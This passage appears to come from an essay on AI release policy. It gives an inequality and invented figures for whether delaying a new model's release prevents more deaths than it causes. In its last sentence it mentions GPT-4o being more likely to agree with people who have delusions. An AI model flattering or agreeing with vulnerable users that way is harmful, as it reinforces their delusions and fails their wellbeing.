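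The argument from scale overstates what a company gains by withholding a model, because the previous model stays public. Withholding the new one prevents only the extra harm it would have done. Let $a$ be the extra deaths a year that release would cause, $d$ the delay in years, $N$ the death toll of a catastrophe, and $\Delta p$ the increase in its probability that results from the delay, whether it would start inside the company or outside. The delay does more harm than good if

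$$\Delta p \, N > a\,d$$

Suppose releasing the new model would cause 100 extra deaths a year (an invented figure). Delaying the release by six months would prevent 50 deaths. But if the delay raised the probability of a catastrophe that would kill a million people by more than 1 in 20,000, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented.

Either side of the inequality can be negative. If the new model could help someone make a biological weapon, delay probably lowers the chance of catastrophe, so $\Delta p$ is negative. If the new model is safer for ordinary users than the one it replaces, $a$ is negative and delay leads to more deaths among the public as well. For example, keeping GPT-4o's successors internal would have left people with delusions talking to a model more likely to agree with them.
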